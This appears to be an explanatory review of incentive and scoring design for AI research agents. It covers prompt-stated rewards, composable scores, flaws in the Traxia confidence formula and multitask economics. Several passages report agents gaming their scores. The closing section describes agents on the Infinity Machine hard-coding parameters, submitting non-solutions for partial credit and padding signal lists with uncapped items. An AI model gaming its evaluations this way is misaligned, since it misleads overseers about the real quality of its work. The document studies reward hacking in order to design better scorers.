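# Reward and scoring design for autonomous research agents: gaming, participation and output quality

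## What is an incentive scheme for research agents, and how does it act on them?

A research agent is an AI system that carries out research tasks over many steps with little human direction. Most research agents combine a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to generate more text, with software for searching the literature, running code and posting results. An incentive scheme scores each piece of the agents' work and attaches consequences to the score, such as money, computing time, a place in a ranking or further funding. The field is very young. ClawdLab and Beach.science, two platforms for agents that do science, appeared in early 2026, and some of their reward rules are still only planned.

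One of the two kinds of work at issue is the hypothesis, a claim that an experiment could test. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent on Beach.science that proposed an optimised peptide (a short chain of amino acids) to keep two proteins, MDM2 and p53, apart. p53 suppresses tumours and MDM2 disables it, so a molecule that separates them is a candidate cancer drug. The agent also posted its computed results. Its operator asked for a question that a computer could test, told the agent when to post and helped to install software, but left the scientific reasoning to the agent.

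The other kind is curated data, meaning records that somebody has collected, checked and put into usable form. On ClawdLab, where agents work in small labs with fixed roles, one lab looked for patterns of wrong labels in protein databases. An agent in the role of principal investigator set three literature reviews and later added two more. A second agent carried out reviews, and a third merged the accepted findings into a summary. The summary is groundwork for the next job, which would be correcting the records themselves. The difference between the two kinds matters to anyone who pays for the work, because a platform can often check a corrected record against its source the same day, whereas nobody knows on the day of posting whether the peptide works.

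### Who scores whom

The platform runs the shared service, writes the scoring rule and pays out. The operator is the person or organisation that configures an agent, pays its bills and can collect what it earns. A judge scores the work. The judge may be a verifier, a program that checks submissions without relying on opinion; an LLM judge, a language model that reads and grades the work; a panel of people; or a vote among other agents.

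An agent and its operator are distinct, but they are easy to confuse because the agent does the work and its name appears on the post. On Beach.science, a researcher sets up and funds each agent and can shut it down. The distinction is even less clear there, however, because the agents have their own wallets, which pay for research tools and receive rewards, according to Molecule, one of the two organisations behind the platform.

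Quality, score and reward are also distinct. Quality is what the platform wants, for instance a hypothesis that is new, testable and likely enough to be worth an experiment. The score is a number that stands in for quality, because the platform has to give rewards before anyone can observe quality directly. The reward is whatever follows from the score. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, agents voted on one another's posts. The votes added up to a score called "karma", and the reward for more karma was greater visibility. Karma worked as specified, but Weidener and colleagues cite an early analysis by Riegler and Gautam in which it made cryptocurrency promotions and anti-human manifestos highly visible.

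### Four routes from a score to an agent's behaviour

A bonus works on an employee because the employee wants money. Whether a language model wants anything is disputed, but an incentive scheme can work either way. A score can change what agents do through their instructions, their operators, their supply of computing time and their training. Only the first depends on a model reacting to an offer.

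A model's output depends on its input text. If the operator or the platform includes the scoring rule in that text (for example, points for novelty and deductions for unsupported claims), the rule can change the work from the first step. Any such effect appears within minutes and disappears when someone removes the rule.

Operators also react to scores. An operator who notices that short posts outscore long ones can rewrite the agent's instructions, switch models or schedule more runs. This changes the agent's behaviour even if the scoring rule was never in its prompt. The process takes hours or weeks, depending on how soon the scores come back. In March 2026, Beach.science ran a one-week competition with $2,500 in prizes, and one of its two tracks directly rewarded operators' skill. Entrants had to publish their agent's full configuration and show that it could run all week without drifting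 off topic, crashing or exhausting its budget. Molecule also reports that agents' scores feed back into how their skills and settings are optimised, which would automate part of the operator's job, but this is the platform's own account and includes no measurements.

Computing time works by selection. Every action of an agent costs something, and an agent that cannot cover its costs stops unless somebody subsidises it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) writes the break-even condition for an agent that holds and spends its own funds as

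$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

where $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is expected revenue over some period and the costs are, in order, running the model, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. Suppose one agent spends $1 on each hypothesis and earns $1.50, while another spends $20 on a careful one and earns $15. After a few months only the cheap agent is still posting, although neither agent has changed in any way. The population has changed. Beach.science plans to pay good contributors in inference credits (prepaid computing time for running a model), but it had not deployed them when Weidener and colleagues described the design, so for research platforms this route rests on a specification and some arithmetic.

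An incentive scheme changes a model most deeply through training. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts the model's internal parameters so that outputs with a high reward become more likely. A developer can use platform scores as that reward, or can keep the best-scoring version of an agent and discard the rest. A small model's behavior can change within a few hundred training steps. Most operators rely on large commercial models, where the change has to wait for the next version, usually months away. The model then carries the resulting habits into tasks that nobody scores.

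### Do promised payments and penalties change what models do?

Most experiments from 2025 and 2026 study the first route, an offer or threat written into the prompt. The simplest offer is pay for correct answers. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, including adding numbers, counting zeros in a table and solving small Sudokus. Each model did each task 20 times when promised $0.50 per correct answer and 20 times when told there was no pay. Accuracy was 68.6% when pay was promised and 68.1% when models were told there was none. Some tasks left no room for improvement, such as addition, which every model did perfectly. But when the prompt didn't mention pay at all, average accuracy was only 25% on Sudoku and 27% on counting zeros. The differences between the promised-pay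 and no-pay results showed no pattern by model or task.

Belotti and colleagues explain the result by saying that a model cannot adjust its effort because it always exerts the maximum its architecture allows. This cannot be right in general. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and a panel of three language models compared the results without knowing which prompt had produced which text. When the prompt ended with an exhortation to do well, the text won 76.8% of comparisons against a text the same model wrote without the exhortation. Some of that gain may be due to length, since the exhortation made essays, abstracts and reports longer and the panel tended to favour longer ones, but the models were plainly not already writing as well as they could without it.

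In an experiment by Zhou and Ackerman, models did not write measurably better when the incentive was an outcome they preferred. The researchers asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in one country or in another, and fitted a ranking that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won a competition. Texts written for an outcome near the top of the model's ranking beat texts written for one near the bottom 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The outcomes were good causes and policies rather than payments to the model, so this is not quite a test of pay. The result still suggests that a platform that wants a replication with every submission should ask for one in the task description rather than rely on mentioning a bonus.

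The size of the sum does not seem to matter much either. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), GPT-4o played a set of prisoner's dilemmas at two stakes. Its three average choice rates were 0.95, 0.96 and 0.08 at $50 per point, and 0.95, 0.97 and 0.04 at $5,000 per point. The language of the prompt ought to be irrelevant, but it can matter a great deal. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) found that the compensation a model would accept for its user's inconvenience rose by up to two orders of magnitude when the prompt was not in English. A model's own report of its motivation is also a poor guide to its performance. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), a promise of money raised the motivation that Mistral 7B, a small open model, reported beforehand from 81.0 to 85.0, but its performance fell from 5.11 to 5.01.

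Penalties for wrong answers have fared little better. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points. A model whose chance of being right is $p$ gains on average from answering only if

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

The threshold is 50% at a penalty of 1 and about 99% at a penalty of 100. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 frontier models on mathematics, medical and science questions, with announced penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 points for wrong answers. The models typically declined fewer than 1% of the questions, and they answered wrongly about as often at a penalty of 100 as at a penalty of 1.

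*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). The prompt stated a threshold, for example by telling the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below 75%. On average, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. The models responded to the limit on the form of the reply and hardly at all to the threshold, so an evaluator who looked only at the 91% would have mistaken it for caution.

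Larger models may do somewhat better. Moon notes that four frontier models in a study by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, though at 75% and 90% they still scored lower than if they had always abstained. The results may differ because Kalai and colleagues stated the probability below which to abstain, whereas Mohamadi and colleagues left their models to work it out from the penalty.

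Rewarding an attitude such as caution changes a model's style more readily than the substance of its answers. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open model, the same mathematics questions under a prompt that rewarded caution and under one that rewarded confidence. The model hedged in 13 to 17% of its answers when caution was rewarded and in 4% when confidence was rewarded. Accuracy was identical at medium reasoning effort. At high effort, the model got three more answers right out of 24 under the caution prompt, which is too few to support a conclusion.

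Some stated stakes do change behaviour, most clearly in a bargaining game. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) had two copies of a model divide 100 tokens in proportion to the value each claimed to place on them, so exaggerating could win a larger share. A player that misstated its value had 0, 80 or 250 subtracted from its payoff, and the 250 penalty made lying a certain loss. Across six models, the penalty affected the rate of lying more than the wording of the instructions or the difficulty of the bargain did. In a second game, about contributions to a common pool, the incentive was only a restatement in words, and the wording of the instructions mattered about three times as much. The games differ in other ways too, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

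This result probably differs from the quiz experiments because the bargaining model could calculate its payoff from numbers in the prompt, while a quiz-taker must first estimate its own chance of being right. But being able to calculate is not enough, since the one model in the bargaining game without a separate reasoning phase, a Llama model, barely responded to the penalty. Moon's small models did no better when the prompt supplied the probability that their answer was correct. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule.

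Threats can also make agents behave worse. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) had ten models invest in internet memes, some of them harmful, in a simulated market. When the scenario made an agent's economic survival depend on its returns, the share of harmful choices rose by 15 percentage points on average. This is one simulation with an artificial theme, but it bears on any platform that tells its agents how much budget they have left. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), peer punishment did not make language models more cooperative. In a common-pool game with 20 tokens a round, the option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens, while the models' contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size.

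A penalty shapes a model's behaviour far more when it is used in training than when it is only stated in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues took the same kind of penalty that frontier models had ignored in the prompt and used it as the reward in reinforcement learning. On difficult competition mathematics, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut a small model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model declined 34% of the problems. On logic puzzles, models trained with penalties of 1 to 5 learned to decline 60 to 95% of the hard puzzles and only 5 to 10% of the easy ones. A single model trained to adjust to the penalty stated in its prompt did so only weakly.

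None of these experiments followed a research agent through days of work for a real reward. The tasks were short, the payoffs were mostly fictional, and several of the models were small. The evidence on operators' reactions and on selection through computing time is weaker, consisting only of a platform's description of itself and a break-even formula. There is fairly good evidence that mentioning money in a prompt does little to improve the quality of work on short tasks, and that training on a score has a large effect. It is unknown how strongly operators' reactions and selection through computing time act on a working research platform.

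### Goodhart's law and three ways to fail

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. Goodhart's law is usually shortened to the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Rewarding citations can make them a less reliable measure of usefulness. When citations earn nothing, an agent that cites an earlier hypothesis has probably found it useful. The reward plan for Beach.science would measure a contribution's usefulness partly by citations and engagement from other agents. Once citations earn computing time, an operator with twenty agents can have them cite one another, which raises the count without making the contributions more useful. An operator can easily get that many agents. Weidener and colleagues recount that security researchers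 traced 1.5 million registered agents on Moltbook to about 17,000 human owners.

The citation ring is an example of gaming, which means raising a score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. Machine-learning researchers call this reward hacking. Training on a flawed score is enough to cause it, even if the operator is honest and the model doesn't intend to cheat. Training makes any behavior that raises the score more likely, including tricks that nobody planned.

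Participation can be too low or too high. It is too low when agents or their operators find that contributing takes more resources than the reward justifies, or that the risk of a penalty outweighs any gain. Mohamadi and colleagues saw a small-scale version of this in training, where a model penalized 20 points per wrong answer learned to decline every puzzle. Participation is too high when submitting takes so few resources, relative to the expected reward, that agents post more than anyone can review.

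Poor output is work that is wrong, trivial, unoriginal or impossible to test, even though nobody has gamed the score and the volume is manageable. Molecule reports that some of it on Beach.science comes from agents that run unattended for so long that they lose track of their original instructions and go off topic. The company has begun building reward loops to bring them back on topic.

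## How is a score for research output put together?

A research platform usually looks for several qualities in a piece of work. A dataset, for example, should be accurate, complete and well documented. To pay for the work, the platform has to turn these qualities into one number, commonly by scoring each separately and combining the results. With this approach, called composable scoring, the platform can add, drop or reweight a part without rebuilding the rest.

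"Composable score" has no settled definition. Researchers who train language models mostly talk about rubrics, which are checklists of criteria, and aggregation, the rule that combines the results into a number. In ETHGlobal's *Composia*, a project from a programming contest, "composable" instead describes a reputation that an agent carries from one platform to another. "Quality gate" also varies in meaning. It normally refers to a minimum standard below which work earns nothing, but Weidener and colleagues describe planned gates for Beach.science that would reward work in proportion to its rigour, novelty and usefulness instead of simply accepting or rejecting it.

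Before a platform can combine the parts, it has to put them on a common scale. *RSI-Forge* (2026), a system that turns research papers into tasks for agents, rescales an agent's raw result $v$ as

$$b(v) = \frac{v-w}{u-w}$$

where $w$ is the result of the starting solution and $u$ is the target. If the starting solution is 60% accurate and the target is 80%, an agent that reaches 75% scores 0.75. With a target of 100%, the same agent would score 0.375. Choosing the target therefore changes how much the part counts in any total, before anyone has discussed weights.

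### Sums, products and gates

Suppose a platform scores hypotheses from 0 to 1 on novelty, clarity and evidence. One submission is novel and clear but has no evidence. Another is mediocre on all three.

| Rule | No evidence (0.9, 0.9, 0) | Mediocre (0.55, 0.55, 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Product | 0 | 0.17 |
| Gate (evidence of at least 0.5), then the sum | 0 | 0.55 |

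The sum gives the highest score to the submission without evidence, because its high marks for novelty and clarity make up for its 0 for evidence. The product and the gate both reverse the ranking.

Many scores for agents are nevertheless weighted sums. *DuMateBench* (2026), a test of agents on real-world workflows, gives automatic checks a weight of 0.3 and judged quality a weight of 0.7. A missing file gets 0 for quality, but quality is averaged across files, so an agent that delivers two of three files at 0.9 each still gets 0.6 for quality. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training agents that write research reports, uses weights of 0.70 for a rubric, 0.15 for citations and 0.05 each for format, number of searches and length.

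The simplest score is the share of required steps that a study completes. In the research benchmark behind *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026), a language model reads an agent's report, code and results together and judges whether each step is present. A score of 0.80 means that the judge found support for 80% of the steps, not that the work is 80% good. Because each step counts equally, a study with ten required steps can score 0.9 even if it lacks the control experiment.

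Products are harsh in other ways. Ten parts at 0.9 multiply to 0.35, and if a judge wrongly gives one part a 0, the whole score is 0. The harmonic mean (the number of parts divided by the sum of their reciprocals) is milder. For parts of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, it gives 0.25, while the product gives 0.08 and an equally weighted sum gives 0.63. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analysis, takes the harmonic mean of four competencies and multiplies it by penalty terms for misuse and integrity.

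A gate is crude near its threshold. With a minimum of 0.5, evidence of 0.49 earns nothing and evidence of 0.51 earns the full sum. Gates therefore suit requirements that are close to yes-or-no. *RSI-Forge* gives zero to any submission that breaks the task's rules, however well it performs. A gate can also sit in front of an ordinary sum. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, divide criteria into essential and additional ones and compute the reward as

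$$\tilde r = m_{\text{content}} \cdot m_{\text{format}} \cdot \sum_k w_k s_k$$

where $s_k$ is the score on criterion $k$, $w_k$ is its weight, and each $m$ is either 0 or 1. The content gate closes if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more earn only partial credit. Extra points can't then offset an essential failure. On three sets of training data, models trained this way averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points more across 15 benchmarks than models trained only on answers that a program could check. The method also changed how a judge checks each criterion, so the gate may deserve only part of the credit.

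### What a model learns from a sum

The clearest evidence that the scoring rule matters comes from medicine. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to answer medical questions. An LLM judge marked which criteria on a checklist each answer met, and the reward was the weighted sum of those marks. Training raised the model's checklist score on a medical benchmark from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, written by physicians and never used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

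The researchers explain this as "equal reward, unequal cost". A correct decision about urgency can receive the same reward as a reminder to drink water, but the reminder is far easier to produce. They tested this incentive by editing answers from the untrained model. Naming one more medical item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

They then trained the model again with the same criteria, word for word, but sorted into groups. A group earned its points only if the answer met every criterion in it. The score on the physicians' criteria was 34.9, which recovered about a third of the loss. Changing the weights while keeping the sum gave 25.3, and halving the length limit gave 27.1. A judge that read the whole checklist and gave a single score did at least as well as the groups, at 36.7, so the damage came from rewarding each criterion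 separately, and strict all-or-nothing groups were not essential to reducing it.

The science results are more relevant to research platforms, but they are weaker. Regrouping alone recovered at most 3.2 points, and the full method, which also rewrote the criteria, recovered 7.5. In creative and practical writing, the plain sum did no harm. A language model did all the grading. Even the best medical model trained with regrouping scored well below the untrained model on the physicians' criteria.

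*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, recommends putting secondary rewards behind a gate instead of adjusting the reward weights, so that a model earns them only when its answer is correct. This stopped the gaming in the case it describes, but it worked because the model was at least partly right fairly often. If nearly every attempt fails, nearly every reward is 0 and the model has little to learn from. A platform with a very high standard of evidence would have the same problem with operators, who would get 0 for both near misses and worthless work.

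### Traxia's Epistemic Confidence Score

*Traxia* (Dogah, 2026) proposes a publishing system of the same name in which research agents publish papers, review one another's work and build reputations. The system is mostly a specification. A prototype implements the scoring formula, but peer review is still in development, and Dogah reports no empirical results.

A Traxia paper lists its claims, a confidence interval for each claim, and a reasoning trace, which is an ordered record of the steps from evidence to conclusion. The Epistemic Confidence Score (ECS) is a weighted sum:

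$$\text{ECS} = 0.4\,\bar c + 0.35\,\rho + 0.25\,\tau$$

Here $\bar c$ is the mean claimed confidence, computed from the midpoints of the intervals. Reproducibility, $\rho$, is the share of replications that succeeded, with more weight on those that followed the original method closely. If nobody has tried to replicate the work, $\rho$ is 0.5. Trace completeness, $\tau$, is the share of claims the trace connects to evidence, with each step citing a rule from the platform's list.

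Dogah's worked example is a study of depression among students in Ghana. Its three claims are that heavy social media use goes with higher depression scores, that existing anxiety does not fully explain the link, and that a classifier can predict depression with an AUC above 0.80. (AUC measures how well a classifier separates two groups, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation.) The intervals for these claims are 0.71 to 0.89, 0.61 to 0.84 and 0.80 to 0.91. Dogah rounds the midpoints to 0.80, 0.73 and 0.86 and gives their mean as 0.796. Confidence contributes 0.4 times 0.796, or about 0.318. Nobody has replicated the study, so reproducibility contributes half of its maximum 0.35, or 0.175. Every claim has a complete trace, which earns the full 0.25. The total is 0.743.

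Without the rounding the result is 0.742, a trivial difference. The third interval is a bigger problem because it is the range of the AUC itself, so the example averages a measure of the classifier's accuracy with two degrees of belief. By the same method, a study that proved beyond doubt that a classifier was no better than chance would get about 0.5 for confidence.

### The incentives in the formula

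The author sets the confidence figure, and no term in the formula compares it with what turns out to be true. Raising the average confidence from 0.6 to 1.0 adds 0.16 to the score and requires no research. The ECS is not a proper scoring rule, which would remove the incentive to exaggerate by giving an honest probability the best expected score. Specialist reviewers are supposed to judge whether the stated confidence is accurate, so they may catch some exaggeration.

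An author can also raise the mean confidence without exaggerating. Suppose the Ghana study also contained three trivial claims, perhaps about how many students took part, each with a midpoint of 0.99 and a trace. Its mean confidence would rise from 0.793 to 0.892 and its score from 0.742 to 0.782, but readers would learn nothing new about depression.

The default of 0.5 for unreplicated work creates a reason to avoid replication. Suppose a replication would succeed with probability $q$. The first attempt moves $\rho$ from 0.5 to either 1 or 0, so the expected change in the score is

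$$0.35\,(q - 0.5),$$

which is negative whenever $q$ is below one half. An author who expects replications to fail more often than not does better if nobody tries, and can encourage that by choosing questions that are expensive to test again. Dogah describes the 0.5 as an expression of uncertainty, and as an estimate it is reasonable. As a basis for rewards, it hands 0.175 points to work that nobody has checked.

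The first replication also counts in full, however loosely it follows the original, because its weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula for $\rho$ and cancels out. One careless attempt can therefore move the score by 0.175 until someone attempts a second replication.

The trace is easier to improve than reproducibility. Filling an empty trace adds 0.25 to the score, while raising reproducibility from 0.5 to a perfect 1 adds only 0.175. A language model can write a trace in minutes, but a replication takes somebody else's time and perhaps a laboratory. Completeness is also a weak test of quality, because a complete trace can consist of approved steps applied to a bad dataset.

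These incentives can rank careful work below careless work. If two authors both supply a full trace, one who claims total confidence and has no replications scores $0.4 + 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.825$. The other, who claims a confidence of 0.7 and has seen four of five equally close replications succeed, scores $0.28 + 0.28 + 0.25 = 0.81$.

The score would also affect payment. Traxia's proposed research bounties reward answers to set questions, and when several papers qualify, they would share the bounty in proportion to their scores. New papers will rarely have replications by then, so $\rho$ will usually be 0.5 for all of them. The split would then depend on confidence and trace, both of which the author writes. If two papers had the same confidence as the Ghana study, but one had a full trace and the other had none, they would receive about 60% and 40% of the bounty. Both would first have to satisfy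 a human reviewer.

### Do the rankings survive new weights?

Dogah chose the weights by judgement and plans to calibrate them later. Dogah claims that if one paper outscores another under the default weights, it should stay ahead when each weight moves by up to 0.1 in either direction, provided that the differences between the two papers' scores on each part add up to more than 0.05.

The claim is false. Suppose a confident paper scores 0.9 for confidence, 0.5 for reproducibility and 0.5 for trace, and a well-traced paper scores 0.5 for confidence, 0.5 for reproducibility and 1.0 for trace. The differences between their scores add up to 0.9, far above the required 0.05.

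| Weights | Confident paper | Well-traced paper |
|---|---|---|
| Default (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) | 0.66 | 0.625 |
| Permitted (0.3, 0.35, 0.35) | 0.62 | 0.675 |

The condition fails because it doesn't account for the direction of the differences. The confident paper scores 0.4 higher on confidence and 0.5 lower on trace, so it ranks higher only when the weight on trace is less than 0.8 times the weight on confidence. Large differences in opposite directions make a ranking depend on the weights.

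Since no weight moves by more than 0.1, two papers cannot swap order if the gap between their default scores is larger than a tenth of the summed differences between their scores on each part. Here the gap is 0.035 and a tenth of the summed differences is 0.09, so this condition is not met. The papers also cannot swap order under any weights if one is at least as good on every part and better on at least one.

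A platform with real submissions can test directly whether its rankings change when the scoring does. *DMAIC-Bench* did this by scoring agents only on the route they took through a task. The new ranking correlated at 0.90 with the original and kept the same leader, but one agent dropped out of the top three. That may be good enough for a research comparison, but it is less acceptable on a platform that pays only the top three.

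### Why effort moves to the cheap parts

Economists had worked out the underlying problem long before research agents existed. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) asks why employers so often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test results. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested basics and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

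Suppose an agent spends $t_m$ hours on a task that the employer can measure and $t_u$ hours on one that the employer can't, and that the cost of the work to the agent, $C(t_m + t_u)$, depends only on total hours. An extra hour on each task earns $a_m$ and $a_u$. The agent will divide its time between the tasks only if

$$a_m = a_u = C'(t_m + t_u),$$

since otherwise it could earn more for the same effort by moving an hour to the better-paid task. The employer can't reward what it can't measure, so $a_u = 0$. Any positive $a_m$ then draws all the effort to the measured task. If the result is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract contains no incentive pay at all. This conclusion depends on the assumption that people will do some work for a fixed wage, which is plausible for teachers. An agent whose operator pays for every run is a different matter.

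The result is less bleak when work on one task makes the other easier. If measurement is exact and the agent does some of both tasks, Holmstrom and Milgrom's best rate of pay for the measured task is

$$a_m = B_m - B_u\,\frac{C_{mu}}{C_{uu}}$$

where $B_m$ and $B_u$ are the values to the employer of a little more work on each task. $C_{mu}$ is the amount by which work on one task raises the cost of further work on the other, and $C_{uu}$ is how fast the unmeasured task becomes more costly as the agent does more of it. With both values at 1 and a cost ratio of 0.5, the best rate is 0.5. With a ratio of −0.5, it is 1.5. This is the best case for paying for traces. An honest record of an analysis may make the analysis easier to check and repeat, in which case the platform should pay more for it than the record is worth alone. A trace full of empty steps has no such benefit.

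Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, restate the argument for AI agents. In their model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities. Its behaviour follows a mixture of the score and the buyer's true aims, so that quality $i$ gets the effective weight

$$\tilde w_i = \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i$$

where $r_i$ is the weight in the score, $w_i$ is the true weight, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the influence of the score. For a quality that the score leaves out, $r_i$ is 0.

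Suppose a buyer values evidence and clarity equally, with weights of 0.5 each, but scores only clarity. Let $\lambda$ be 0.5, and let each quality equal the square root of the hours spent on it. The effective weights are then 0.75 for clarity and 0.25 for evidence. Out of ten hours, the agent spends nine on clarity and one on evidence, although the buyer would have wanted five on each. Compared with an even split, the score rises from 2.24 to 3, and the true value of the work falls from 2.24 to 2.

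Wang and Huang prove that, under their assumptions, some misallocation remains as long as the score has any influence and leaves out any quality. They also argue that adding tools worsens the problem, because the number of ways to misuse tools together grows faster than the number of tools: ten tools form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. The size of this effect depends on how many pairs interact. The paper contains no experiments.

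Their argument requires only that the score affect how a model divides its effort, not that the model want anything. Promising models pay did little to improve their work on short tasks, so the argument probably applies more to operators and to training. The medical experiment fits the argument well, because the model was trained on a summed score and learned to collect the easy points.

Costs alone can produce a similar result. An agent with a limited budget raises its score most by spending on the part that adds the most points per dollar. If a full trace costs $1 and a set of successful replications costs $100, the trace earns 0.25 points per dollar in Traxia and the replications earn 0.00175. These prices are invented, but their ratio would have to change by a factor of more than 140 before replication earned more points per dollar.

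Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is for an employer to put easily measured work into one job with strong incentives and the rest into another with weak ones. A research platform could reward one agent for each record that passes a check and give another a fixed computing budget to look for hypotheses. It would still have to decide which agents deserve the fixed budgets.

### Red teams, stakes and adjustable weights

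Dogah expects some gaming and considers the main risk to be trace inflation, in which an agent fills its trace with steps that satisfy the formal test but contain no real reasoning. Dogah proposes red-team reviewers, stakes and adjustable weights as defences.

Red-team reviewers are agents whose only job is to find flaws, and they earn reputation when a challenge leads to a revision. This is the most promising of the three defences because the reviewers gain from exposing an empty trace. But it could also reward many petty challenges that authors accept to save time. Dogah concedes that an agent capable of good research could invent a convincing trace after the fact, and that no outside reader can be certain which trace the agent followed.

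A platform could support the reviewers with a second score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a paper on gaming in rubric-based training, compares marks from the judge that sets the reward with marks from a stronger judge. If the gap widens during training, this suggests that the model is learning to game the weaker judge, whereas a constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter. Traxia could rescore a sample of papers with a stronger judge and check whether the gap grows as agents learn the formula.

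Stakes, which are only a proposal so far, would make agents and people who vouch for a paper lose reputation if its trace proves to be inflated. They can deter inflation only if somebody detects it. The formal definition also covers fewer cases, because it imposes the penalty when a paper is retracted, and a correct paper with an inflated trace may never be retracted.

Adjustable weights are the weakest defence. Traxia's weights must add up to 1, so taking 0.1 from the trace means adding it elsewhere. Moving it to confidence shifts weight from a part that authors can pad to one that they simply declare. Moving it to reproducibility raises the points that unreplicated work gets by default from 0.175 to 0.225. Adjusting the weights can also reverse rankings, as with the confident and well-traced papers, and it did not repair the medical model.

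Counting the trace only after at least one successful replication would deal with padding more directly, because an empty trace would earn nothing by itself. But new papers have no replications, so at first authors would get no credit for honest traces either. The rule would work only if the platform also paid somebody to replicate new papers soon after they appeared.

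## How often do research agents game their scores, and does the habit spread?

The weaknesses in Traxia's formula are predictions, because Dogah reports no results from agents that worked for the score. But agents have already exploited comparable weaknesses in scorers in use. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes four cases, and in most of them the agents needed only one round of work to exploit the scorer.

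The Infinity Machine is a system for finding better solutions to technical problems, mostly in mathematics, physics and computing. In each round, a few agents running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 get up to an hour each to improve on an earlier solution to a problem. They see a public score, but if the problem has hidden data, a second score that no agent sees determines what counts as a result. The agents earn no money, but a high public score makes later agents more likely to build on a solution.

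### Four gamed scorers

In one task, agents had to build the smallest transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) that can add two ten-digit numbers. The scorer checked the sums and counted the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. One agent legitimately got down to five parameters. In the next session, an agent got the count down to one in two and a half minutes by writing the other four into the program as fixed constants, which the scorer didn't count. Ganesan changed the scorer to count any constant used as a parameter, and the total went back to five.

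Another task was to find a larger quantum error-correcting code on seven qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. The best known code of the required kind has size 24, and the theoretical limit is 26. The verifier measured how far a candidate of size $K$ fell short of being a code, as a residual $r$ that is zero for a true code. It counted a residual below $10^{-9}$ as zero, and gave larger residuals up to 1 partial credit:

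$$\text{value} = (K-1) + 0.999 \cdot \frac{-\log_{10} r}{9}$$

An agent submitted a candidate of size 25 with a residual of 0.072. The candidate was not a code, but it scored 24.127, more than the 24 that a genuine code of size 24 receives. Ganesan now gives partial credit only for residuals below 0.01. This probably makes the exploit harder but still possible, since a failed candidate of size 25 with a residual of 0.005 would presumably still outrank the genuine code.

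The other two cases come from a search for planets in data from TESS, a NASA space telescope that records the brightness of stars. A planet's passage in front of its star, called a transit, causes a small dip in brightness. Agents submitted lists of signals, and a program that Ganesan calls a referee remeasured each signal in the raw data and gave credit for those it accepted.

The first referee did not check whether a dip in a star's brightness was physically possible. Agents claimed transits that were 500 to 1,200% deep, although a planet can't block more than 100% of a star's light. They also submitted sudden steps in brightness and about 90 eclipsing binaries, which are pairs of stars that pass in front of each other and are easy to find. Ganesan added physical limits, a test for steps, and a comparison with neighbouring stars to expose faults in the data. Under the stricter referee,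 the same list's score fell from 94.5 to 30.5 on the public data and from 77.5 to 21.75 on the hidden data.

The new referee capped the total credit for eclipsing binaries and for variable stars, but not for single dips (1 credit each) or pairs of dips (3 credits each). An agent wrote in its notebook that "extra credit lies in uncapped single events" and in pairs, then submitted 240 single dips and 39 pairs. For each pair, it gave the gap between the two dips as the planet's orbital period. The list would have earned 357 credits if the referee had accepted everything. Ganesan cancelled the session, capped both classes and began requiring at least three dips.

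Of 104 recorded runs, 39 beat the score of the solution they started from. Eight of those 39 owed some or all of their gain to a flawed scorer that Ganesan later fixed. Those eight were 8% of all runs but 21% of the apparent improvements. A platform that pays for improvements would face the 21% rate, because gaming the scorer makes a run eligible for payment.

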